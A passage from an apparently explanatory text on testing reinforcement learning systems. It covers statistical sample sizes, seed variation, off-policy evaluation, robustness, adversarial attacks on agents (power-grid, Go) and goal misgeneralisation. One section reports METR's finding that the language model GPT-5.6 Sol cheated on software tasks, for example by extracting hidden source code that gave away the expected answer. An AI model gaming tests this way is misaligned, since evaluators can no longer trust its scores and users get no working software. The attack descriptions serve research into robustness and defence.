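trials. With a true rate of 60.2%, that is about 162,000. With a true rate of 65%, it is about 250. Both figures give the team only an even chance of success, because half the time the observed rate will come out below the true one. For an 80% chance it would need about 370,000 and 580. Training a better vehicle is likely to be easier than proving that a marginal one passes.

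The verification team's results support the same conclusion but don't establish it. The team measured 60.8% in 500 random trials, and its formal model, built from another 5,000, gave 60.4%. Even treating the model's figure as a direct count and pooling all 6,500 trials would give a one-sided lower bound of about 59.4%.

Imrie and colleagues report collisions in 7.56% of 1,000 trials, which would be 75.6 trials, not a whole number. Either the team ran a different number of trials or the percentage is wrong. The discrepancy hardly matters for SR3, since 75 or 76 collisions would put the top of the 95% interval just over 9%, below the limit of 10%. But a reviewer rechecking the evidence would still have to ask which number is correct.

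The procedure allows a team to train several candidate policies and keep the one that does best on the internal test, so the winning score may be too high. If five candidates all had a true arrival rate of 58.4%, the best of them would score about 60.2% on average, through luck alone. The procedure also requires fresh trials by a separate team, which guard against this.

The simple formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, and at exactly those values it gives a standard error of zero. Wilson's interval, which *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses, still works there: 50 successes in 50 attempts give a range of 92.9% to 100%. Checking a requirement that failures be very rare would take far more than 50 trials without a failure.

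### Variation between training runs

All 1,000 trials used the same trained network, so they capture only the variation between episodes. Training is also partly random, because chance affects the network's initial weights, its exploratory actions and the order in which it learns from experience. With a different random seed (the number that starts the random number generator), the same program would have produced a different network, which might have arrived in 70% of missions, or 45%.

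The kind of variation that matters depends on the claim. SR1 concerns the network that goes into the vehicle, so testing one network over many episodes is enough. Claiming that the training method reliably produces acceptable vehicles, or that next year's retrained version will be as good, requires testing many networks. *Let's Play Again* (2019) calls a single trained network a "seeded model" and studies how much its results vary, separately from the differences between networks.

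Treating repeated missions by the same trained network as independent trials can make an uncertain result look precise. Suppose five of ten trained networks always arrive and five never do. If the team ran 100 missions with each and treated them as 1,000 independent trials, it would report 50%, give or take 3 points. An interval calculated from the ten networks' averages would run from about 12% to 88%. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses the second method for its main results, averaging the episodes within each run before calculating the uncertainty across runs.

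Researchers ignored much of this variation for years. Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task with identical settings, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a standard test gave such a gap a probability of 0.0016, although only the random seeds differed. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such gaps can occur, but not how often. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found the same instability in the algorithm DDPG, and noted that several code libraries included tools to search for the best seed. Yet every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018). In Henderson and colleagues'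 tests, results also varied by implementation, with three versions of the algorithm TRPO earning average returns of 205, 834 and 1,939 on the same task with the same network size.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how using only a few training runs affected published comparisons. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a paper with few runs might have reported. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable median score would take 50 to 100, and found that one algorithm may well be better than a rival with higher published scores. Some apparent progress came from scoring runs by their best result during training, which gives a higher number than the final result.

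They recommended reporting intervals instead of single numbers, and using the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs so that a few extreme ones cannot affect it. The interquartile mean makes sense for comparing algorithms but suits a safety requirement badly, because it discards the worst quarter of the runs, which would include the vehicles that crash.

Practice in 2026 is better but uneven. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained each algorithm 20 times on eight simulated safety tasks to see how quickly the uncertainty shrinks as runs are added. The 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, then narrowed slowly. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 runs, because training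 occasionally failed altogether. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree and gave a narrower interval than all 20, so a narrow interval from a few runs is weak evidence that a result is reliable.

Computing time explains much of the unevenness. Tomilin and colleagues ran all their experiments in two weeks on one graphics processor, and estimate that the same work would take close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium, the simulator used for the delivery vehicle. Even with more seeds, a comparison can still depend on the training settings. Changing one setting raised three methods' reward on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake a competing method.

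Language models show the same problem at a higher price per run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between reinforcement learning runs. The number of runs needed for each of two versions under comparison is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, $\Delta$ is the improvement to detect, and the two $z$ values, 1.96 and 0.84, correspond to 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A 5-point gain needs 16 runs per version, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99.

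Those numbers depend heavily on $\sigma$. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds per setting and found standard deviations of about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model, and up to about one point for a smaller one. With a standard deviation of one point, four runs per version would be enough to detect a 2-point gain. But a standard deviation estimated from three runs is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be six times as large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy differed more between three seeds of one fine-tuned model than between any of the training recipes tested. The same three models all reasoned in the intended language every time, so a developer cannot assume that all of a model's properties vary equally between seeds.

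A language model's score varies between runs of the same test, even without retraining. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran fixed coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. Depending on the agent and its settings, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should make a model's choices deterministic, did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. The 15.5% is the relevant figure for an agent working unsupervised, though the 52.9% may matter to a programmer who can check every attempt.

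### Estimating success from old records

All these tests require someone to run the policy. A hospital cannot try an unproven dosing policy on patients to see how many survive, so researchers estimate its value from records of what doctors did, which is called off-policy evaluation. Its basic method, importance weighting, gives a record more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the doctors to choose the same treatment. If the doctors followed policy $\mu$ and the new policy is $\pi$, the estimate from $n$ records is

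$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where the product runs over the decisions in record $i$, and $G_i$ is 1 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise.

Suppose doctors give 20% of patients a high dose and 80% a low one, and the new policy would reverse those shares. A high-dose record then has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a low-dose record a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Among ten recorded patients, six of the eight on the low dose survived, as did both on the high dose. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is (6 × 0.25 + 2 × 4)/10 = 95%. If one of the two high-dose patients had died, the estimate would have been 55%. One patient moves the estimate by 40 percentage points because, with such unequal weights, the ten records give only about as much information as three equally weighted ones.

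Treatments with many decisions are even harder to evaluate, because the weights multiply. If the new policy always recommends the same dose and doctors chose that dose half the time, only one record in 1,024 will match the policy over ten decisions. All the others get a weight of zero, so a database of 10,000 patients would leave about ten usable records. The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival.

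Sepsis treatment became the best-known test of these assumptions. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) learned a policy for fluids and blood-pressure drugs from hospital records. They estimated that the policy's value was on average higher than that of the doctors' decisions, and reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its advice. A few months earlier, in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had used sepsis to show how such evidence can be misleading. A few patients can dominate the weighted average, and the result can depend on how researchers summarise a patient's history.

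Comparing patients who did and didn't receive the recommended dose is also flawed because doctors tend to give the largest doses to the sickest patients. A policy that recommends modest doses will therefore match the care of people who were likely to survive anyway. The records alone could not show that the learned policy was better than the doctors, although this does not prove that it was bad.

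### When the scoring rule decides the result

So far, it has been clear which episodes succeeded. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could not assume this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, on software tasks in June 2026. METR reports a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

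GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, and doing so gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). When METR left them out, the estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

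Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Excluding these attempts avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR does not consider any of the three resulting numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

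For someone who wants working software, cheating is a failure even if the model could have completed the task without it. Finding the limits of the model's abilities would require closing the loopholes and running the tasks again.

### Choosing the metric, the data and the threshold

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that an accuracy figure always depends on choices about which errors matter. The developer has to select metrics, decide how to balance them, choose the test data and a way to estimate uncertainty, and set a threshold. (The EU's AI Act demands an "appropriate" level of accuracy from high-risk systems without making these choices for them.)

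In melanoma detection, missing a cancer is usually worse than sending a healthy patient for another examination, but plain accuracy counts the two errors equally. A developer could penalise missed cancers more heavily, but would then have to weigh a patient's death numerically against the health system's time. Reporting the two errors separately is more transparent, although someone must still make that judgement when setting a threshold for each. The vehicle's success rate has the same weakness, since a collision and an empty battery both count as one failed mission. It therefore cannot replace the separate limit on collisions.

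The same policy can pass or fail depending on the test data. The vehicle's arrival rate drops from 60.8% to 57.6% when it starts close to the obstacle. Taken at face value, this drop means that the vehicle would miss SR1 if more than about a quarter of real missions started there. That could easily happen if the depot were next to the obstacle, so the team has to find out where missions will begin before it can say how accurate the vehicle is.

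The threshold depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a program that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform the dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to. A threshold also needs a rule for handling uncertainty in the measured rate. With 602 arrivals, the vehicle passes SR1 if the observed rate has to reach 60%, but it would have needed 626 if the one-sided 95% lower bound had to exceed 60%.

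## Robustness: against which changes, and by which measure

An accuracy figure holds only for the test conditions, so a vehicle that will meet other conditions also needs a robustness requirement. "The vehicle shall be robust to sensor errors" is incomplete because it does not specify the kind of error, its size or the performance the vehicle must keep. A complete version, with invented numbers, might read: "When each of the 48 range readings is wrong by up to 5%, independently of the others and with a new error at every time step, the vehicle shall still arrive in at least 55% of missions and collide in at most 12%."

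Whether a system counts as robust can depend on the measure. When the published vehicle started beside the obstacle, it arrived only slightly less often but spent 50% more time in unsafe zones. Someone who looked only at arrivals would call it fairly robust to that change, but someone responsible for the cargo would not, because of the extra time in unsafe zones.

Researchers also use "robust" for different disturbances. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez trace "robust reinforcement learning" to Morimoto and Doya, who meant robustness to both input disturbances and errors in the model of the environment. Iyengar, working at about the same time, considered only uncertainty about the transition probabilities, so a method that is robust in this sense can still fail when a sensor drifts. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez include uncertainty in everything the agent receives.

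### Where a disturbance enters

A disturbance can enter the loop of observation, action and reward at several points.

| Entry point | What changes | Example for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The policy receives $\tilde{s}$ when the true state is $s$ | A sensor reads 5% too far |
| Actions | The environment executes $\tilde{a}$ when the policy chose $a$ | A worn motor turns the left wheel too slowly |
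| Dynamics | The transition probabilities differ from those in training | The floor is wet or the load heavier |
| Reward | The learner receives $\tilde{r}$ when it earned $r$ | A fault records a crash as a normal stop |
| Other agents | Someone else's behaviour changes the outcome | A second vehicle blocks the route |

A disturbed reward harms a policy only while it is learning, because the finished vehicle reads its sensors but receives no rewards. Deliberately corrupting the training experience is called data poisoning. Disturbances at the other entry points matter both in training and in use. Other agents count as part of the dynamics as long as their behaviour stays the same, but an opponent that studies the policy and adapts to it is a much harder test than a fixed change such as a wet floor.

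Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than 60 simulated tasks, around a similar classification. Testers choose where the disturbance enters, how often it acts and whether it is present during training. They also choose one of four modes: random noise, an adversary's deliberate choice, a change in the robot itself (a torso lengthened from 0.3 to 0.5 units) or a change in its surroundings (a table placed further away). A robustness requirement should state whether the policy is trained with the disturbance or first exposed to it in testing, because the two results support different claims.

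### Resilience, generalisation and safety

Robustness concerns how much performance a system loses, and resilience concerns how quickly and fully it recovers. Suppose a gust pushes two vehicles off course. The first drifts ten centimetres and stays that far off for the rest of the mission, while the second drifts a metre and returns to its course within twenty steps. The first is more robust and the second more resilient. Near an obstacle, the first is probably preferable.

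Generalisation means performing well in situations that training did not include, even when nothing is faulty. Xu and colleagues class tampering with a self-driving car's camera image as a robustness problem, and a move to another city or season as a generalisation problem. The boundary is blurred, since a wet floor could belong to either. In practice, a robustness claim can be distinguished by specifying in advance which changes it covers, whereas people usually hope for generalisation to situations nobody has listed.

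Safety only partly overlaps with robustness. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four meanings of "safe" in the literature: performing consistently, staying within constraints, having the right objective, and accepting human intervention. Only the first comes close to robustness. A vehicle that crashes in 15% of missions, with or without sensor noise, is robust to the noise but violates its collision limit in both cases.

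### The worst case as an equation

The standard mathematical treatment replaces the single set of transition probabilities $P$ with an *uncertainty set*, which contains every environment the system might meet. The policy should then maximise its return in the worst of them. If the set allows each state and action its own range of transition probabilities, $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, the best achievable worst-case value satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

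$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, where a state's value is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state. The minimum acts like an opponent who sees the chosen action and picks the least favourable probabilities from the set. An algorithm can start from any guess for $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing.

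A machine with two speeds shows the effect. Running fast earns a reward of 1 per step and running slowly earns 0.8, until a failure ends the episode. Under nominal conditions, the probability of failure per step is 0.01 at both speeds. In the worst case, it rises to 0.05 at the fast speed and 0.02 at the slow one. If a speed earns $r$ per step and fails with probability $q$, its expected undiscounted return $V$ satisfies $V = r + (1-q)V$, so $V = r/q$.

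| Speed | Reward per step | Nominal total | Worst-case total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 1/0.01 = 100 | 1/0.05 = 20 |
| Slow | 0.8 | 0.8/0.01 = 80 | 0.8/0.02 = 40 |

The fast speed is optimal under the ordinary equation. The robust equation becomes $V = \max(1 + 0.95V,\ 0.8 + 0.98V)$, whose solution is 40. At that value, the fast speed yields 39 and the slow speed yields 40, so the robust policy uses the slow speed. This doubles the worst-case total from 20 to 40 but reduces the total under nominal conditions by 20%.

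### Choosing the uncertainty set

The result depends heavily on the size of the set, which the equation does not specify. If the two failure probabilities rise together from their nominal to their worst values, the choice flips only one eleventh of the way. At that point the fast speed fails with probability 0.0136 and the slow one with 0.0109, and both have a total of about 73. An engineer who thought the full range too wide could cut it by 90% without changing the recommendation, but cutting it slightly more would reverse it.

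Engineers can set the range from data. Suppose they record 1,000 steps at each speed and see 10 failures at each. The upper end of Wilson's 95% interval is about 1.8% for both, which gives worst-case totals of 55 for fast and 44 for slow, so fast is still the better choice. Now suppose they record 10,000 steps at the slow speed and see 100 failures. The upper end for slow drops to 1.2% and its worst-case total rises to 66, so slow becomes the better choice, although the observed failure rates are identical. A range set this way penalises whichever speed the engineers have tested least. That may be sensible, but a reviewer should know that it is the reason for the choice. The range also covers only estimation error. If all the steps took place on a dry floor, recording more of them would not account for the failure rate on a wet floor.

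Other sets come from engineering knowledge, such as a sensor's stated tolerance, or from how much an attacker could change without being detected. In the power-grid study described below, the nominal limit on tampering is 10% because, according to earlier work, the grid's own error checks cannot detect changes up to that size.

Xu and colleagues note that solving the worst-case problem for an arbitrary uncertainty set is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Researchers usually assume *rectangularity*, which means that the worst case for each state and action is independent of all the others. The robust Bellman equation relies on this assumption, and some deterministic policy is then always optimal. If the sets are independent only between states, the best policy may have to choose its actions at random.

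A rectangular set treats the uncertainty in each state as independent, so it can include environments that cannot occur. Suppose the vehicle must cross two halls, and a leak has made the floor of exactly one of them slippery. The chance of failure is 10% in the slippery hall and 1% in the dry one, so the vehicle crosses both with probability 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. A rectangular set would also include the case where both floors are slippery, which lowers the worst-case probability to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The vehicle would then fail a requirement of 85% because of a case that cannot occur. Researchers have proposed sets that link the states to avoid this, but Xu and colleagues listed the choice of a proper structure as an open problem in 2022.

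A common objection to this approach is that planning for the worst makes policies too cautious. In the example of the two speeds, suppose conditions in each episode are either nominal throughout or, with probability $w$, at their worst throughout. The fast speed then earns $100 - 80w$ on average and the slow one $80 - 40w$, so fast is better whenever $w$ is below one half. An operator who believes that bad conditions occur one time in ten therefore expects to earn 16 points less per episode by following the robust policy.

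Distributionally robust methods reduce this loss by treating the probabilities of the environments as uncertain. If the operator is sure only that $w$ is at most 0.3, the worst case is $w = 0.3$, which gives 76 for fast and 68 for slow, so the machine runs fast. Another approach is to minimise the largest regret across the environments. Fast has a regret of 20 in bad conditions and slow has a regret of 20 in nominal ones, so the two tie. Choosing a speed by coin toss at the start of each episode reduces the expected regret to 10 in both conditions.

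The objection is strongest where losses are frequent, small and replaceable. If a failure injures someone, an average over good and bad conditions is the wrong measure, and a 20% loss of output may be acceptable. That loss is also not inevitable. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, one algorithm for learning under safety constraints performed better when trained with disturbances than without them. A team can also train a policy for average conditions and use the worst case only for testing, as long as the policy passes.

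### When the observations are false

A false observation is harder to plan for than a change in the dynamics, because the policy does not know which state it is in. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this with an adversary that shows the policy a state $\nu(s)$ in place of the true state $s$. The false state must come from a permitted set $B(s)$, for example all readings within the sensor's margin of error. The environment itself continues from the true state. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value under the strongest such adversary satisfies

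$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big]$$

The false state $\hat{s}$ appears only in the policy's choice of action, while the transition and the reward depend on the true state $s$. The formula has no maximum over actions because the policy cannot pick the best action for a state it does not observe.

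Finding the best policy under such an adversary is therefore harder. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the adversary always shows the policy a state that calls for a different action. The policy that is optimal without an adversary then gets no reward, whereas one that picks actions at random gets some, because its actions don't depend on what it observes. They also prove that a single best policy may not exist, because improving the worst-case value of one starting state can lower that of another. A requirement about false observations thus needs to specify which starting states count, and how much.

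They did find a limit on the damage. The loss of value is at most $\alpha$ times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted false observation can cause, where

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max |R|$$

This is a weak guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 and no return can exceed 100, so the limit is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about half a percentage point. The limit is more useful as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for policies whose actions change a lot when the observation changes a little, and compared the results with standard PPO on three simulated walking robots. Each observed variable could change by at most 0.075 (0.05 for Walker2d) on a normalised scale. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

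| Robot and training | No disturbance | Random noise | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper, with penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d, standard | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker2d, with penalty | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid, standard | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid, with penalty | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

The standard Hopper policy kept 92% of its return under random noise, but 23% under an attack with the same limit on size. The standard Humanoid policy scored slightly higher with noise than without, but lost more than four fifths of its return under the attack. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 took a standard player from winning every point to losing every point.

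The penalty helped in all three cases and did not lower the undisturbed return. With DDPG, however, it reduced Hopper's undisturbed return by 7% while raising its return under attack from 606 to 1,609. Mixing attacked episodes into PPO's training, a standard defence for image classifiers, made the policies much worse. With attacks on half the training steps, Hopper's undisturbed return fell to 174. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), alternated between training the policy and training an adversary.

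These defences address only small errors in observations. Gu and colleagues found that a method designed for changing dynamics still performed much worse when gravity and wind varied during the task, or when the robot's torso and foot changed length. They attribute part of the problem to methods that address a single type of disturbance and to tests that researchers tailor to their own algorithms.

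### A power-grid controller under three kinds of disturbance

Electricity grids are a good place to compare disturbances, because faulty measurements are routine there and deliberate tampering is a real concern. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tests a reinforcement learning agent that relieves overloaded power lines, mainly by switching how lines connect at substations. The agent is meant to recommend an action to a human dispatcher, who can accept it or look for another. The test network was the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard model of a grid. The results are averages over 35 simulated episodes, each lasting up to four weeks (8,064 five-minute steps).

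A separate program altered the agent's measurements of generation, load and line flow, but left the grid itself untouched. It came in three versions:

- The random version imitates faulty equipment. At each step, with a probability between 20% and 100%, it picks one measurement, then either sets it to zero (one time in five) or multiplies it by a random factor. Each fault lasts half an hour on average.
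- The gradient-based version imitates an attacker who can query the agent but not look inside it. At every step it estimates how each measurement affects the agent's preference for its best action. It then shifts the measurements, by at most 10% each, to weaken that preference.
- The learned version is itself a reinforcement learner, which trains to reduce the agent's performance. It decides when to attack and how. It can replace up to three measurements with zero or a very large number, or make changes of up to 10% that steer the agent towards a particular wrong action.

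Three measures compare the agent's performance with and without the disturbance: total reward, the number of steps before the grid fails, and reward per action. Reward per action shows whether an agent keeps the grid running only through many extra interventions, which cost money. Two other measures record how often the disturbance changed the agent's action and how similar the new action was to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.

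| Measure | Random | Gradient-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Mostly above 90% | Above 90% | Below 30% |
| Steps survived | Mostly above 90% | Above 90% | Below 30% |
| Reward per action | Clearly reduced | Above 120% | Below 30% |
| Actions changed per 1,000 steps | 6.1 to 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Similarity of the changed action | 0.004 to 0.005 | 0.240 | 0.025 |

The random version reduced reward and survival to below 90% only when it added a new fault at every step. An assessor who had stopped after the first two tests would have reported that the controller was robust.

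The gradient-based attack was milder than random faults, so an adversarial test is not necessarily a severe one. The attack altered every measurement at every step but changed fewer than two actions in a thousand, and the new actions were comparatively close to the originals. The learned attack changed only about 60% more actions than the heaviest random faults did, and its new actions were, if anything, slightly closer to the originals. Its much greater damage probably came from altering the right measurements at the right moments.

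However, the comparison is uneven because the learned attacker could blank a measurement or make it enormous, while the gradient-based one was limited to changes of 10%. Tjhay and colleagues' results show that this agent has severe weaknesses, but not how much of the damage came from learning when to strike and how much from the larger changes. Testing a learned attacker restricted to 10% throughout would separate these effects.

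The study measured resilience by comparing the agent's reward with what it would have earned undisturbed. The degradation time runs from the start of a decline to its lowest point, and the restoration time from there to the best level that follows. In one example under the gradient-based attack, reward fell for about 190 steps (roughly 16 hours) and recovered over the next 110 (roughly 9 hours). The study also measured the area between the two reward curves, which combines the depth and duration of the loss. Tjhay and colleagues also tracked how far the state of the grid departed from the undisturbed one. Restoration by this measure took an average of 288 to 339 steps under random faults, 452 under the gradient-based attack and 1,057 (nearly four days) under the learned attack.

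Some of the resilience figures could mislead if read alone. The learned attack caused only 0.38 declines in reward per 1,000 steps, the fewest of any disturbance, and a smaller area between the curves than random faults at a probability of 40%. This is probably because the grid failed so early. A blackout ends the episode, so the agent cannot show a slow recovery afterwards, and recovery times make sense only alongside the survival figure.

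Tjhay and colleagues set no pass marks, leaving them to be agreed with grid operators in future work. Their study is part of a European project that also covers railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which reports the project's progress up to September 2025, lists 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios. It presents recovery measures as a complement to the robustness that the EU's AI Act requires.

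### Opponents who look for weaknesses

In Go, an opponent can play any legal move, so we can't test robustness only against disturbances of up to 10%. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each program learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, and could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. The best one won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

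The adversary beat KataGo without playing well. Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, although KataGo beats professionals. The adversary exploited a type of position, a large group of stones arranged in a ring, that KataGo misjudges until it is too late. The method also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it. KataGo's average strength therefore did not predict its worst-case performance, even though it had trained against an opponent (itself) from the start.

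An earlier adversary had exploited a different weakness by tricking KataGo into ending the game too soon. Wang and colleagues added a fixed rule that completely blocked this known attack, but when they searched for attacks again, they found the ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more ambitious defences. Because Go has no natural measure of the size of a disturbance, they first defined robustness by three criteria: the program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of compute, and extra thinking time should help it overcome its weaknesses. The second criterion in effect measures the disturbance by the attacker's compute budget.

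The first defence was to train KataGo on examples of the ring positions, which its developer had already begun to do. The improved program never lost to the original adversary, but after further training, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence, the adversary won 92% of games. The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in which the defender and attacker were trained in turn. The final defender beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games. That attacker's share fell to 4% when the defender examined eight times as many positions per move. The last attacker of the arms race, trained with 26% of the defender's computation, still won 42% of games when the defender searched far deeper than that. The third defence used a different type of neural network, and the new program lost 78%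 of games to a retrained adversary.

All three defences made attacks harder, but none stopped them. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, which a novice can learn to defend against after a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, and suggest that training against a large enough collection might work. The bottleneck is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Testing against known attacks doesn't measure robustness to new ones, so a requirement for a system with real opponents should include a new search for weaknesses after every defence, with a stated budget.

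### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

A policy can also fail under changed conditions while remaining competent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the policy still avoided the hazards and ran to the end, mostly ignoring the coin. It had apparently learned to go right, which had earned the same reward during training.

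They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the program gets stuck or dies. Formally, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but its trajectories $\tau$ are better explained by the pursuit of some reward than by an undirected mechanism, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Calculating these probabilities is feasible only in very simple environments, so in most of the experiments they diagnose goal misgeneralisation by watching what the program does. They needed further experiments to favour "go right" over another possible explanation, that the program was seeking the wall beside the coin.

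Their other games show different versions of the mistake. A program that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze was later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another program earned rewards for opening chests, which each needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the program collected them all before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless.

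Such a failure requires training that is varied enough to teach real skills, and a simpler goal that coincides with the intended one in training but not in use. Varying the levels did not help as long as the coin stayed at the end, but placing it at random in just 2% of training levels helped greatly.

A standard robustness test could easily miss the problem. If every destination in the delivery vehicle's training had been next to a wall, the vehicle might have learned to drive to walls. Adding noise to its sensors in the same simulator would not reveal this, because the destinations would still be next to walls. The test has to separate destinations from walls, so whoever designs it must already have considered that the vehicle might be driving to walls.

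Training for average reward gives little protection against a wrongly learned goal when the cases that reveal it are rare. If the coin is away from the end in one level in 1,000, a program that heads for the end and ignores the coin loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, and training may never correct it. On that one level, however, its regret can be the whole value of the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows, within its formal setting, that policies that approximately maximise expected return can misgeneralise their goals, whereas policies that approximately minimise the largest expected regret cannot. In its grid-world experiments, training on randomly varied environments produced goal misgeneralisation, and methods that search for high-regret environments were more resistant to it. These methods did not always find a minimax-regret policy, so the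 theoretical protection did not fully carry over to practice.

### What a pass under random noise shows

Random noise is the easiest disturbance to test, but such tests can miss much larger errors. Suppose a steering command adds up the delivery vehicle's 48 readings with equal weight, and each reading may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction. If the errors are independent and evenly spread over that range, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of $\epsilon\sqrt{48/3} = 4\epsilon$. If every error is $\epsilon$ in the same direction, the sum is $48\epsilon$, or 12 standard deviations, which no practical number of random trials would produce. A real network is not a simple sum, but the gap between noise and attack in Zhang and colleagues' results is consistent with this calculation.

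Sensor errors can all have the same sign even without an attacker. If a calibration mistake makes every sensor read 5% too far, all 48 errors are in the same direction, and the vehicle will overestimate its distance to the obstacle. Independent noise of up to 5% would hardly ever produce this pattern, although its maximum size is the same. Testing shared errors as well as independent ones takes little extra work and covers a hazard much more likely than sabotage.

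If a system fails a random noise test, it will do at least as badly in the worst case within the same limits. In Gu and colleagues' tests on a simulated running robot, the performance of standard algorithms fell quickly as random noise increased, and fell most when training had included no noise. Gu and colleagues also had a language model choose disturbances to another robot's observations, and these reduced performance more than random noise from the same range.

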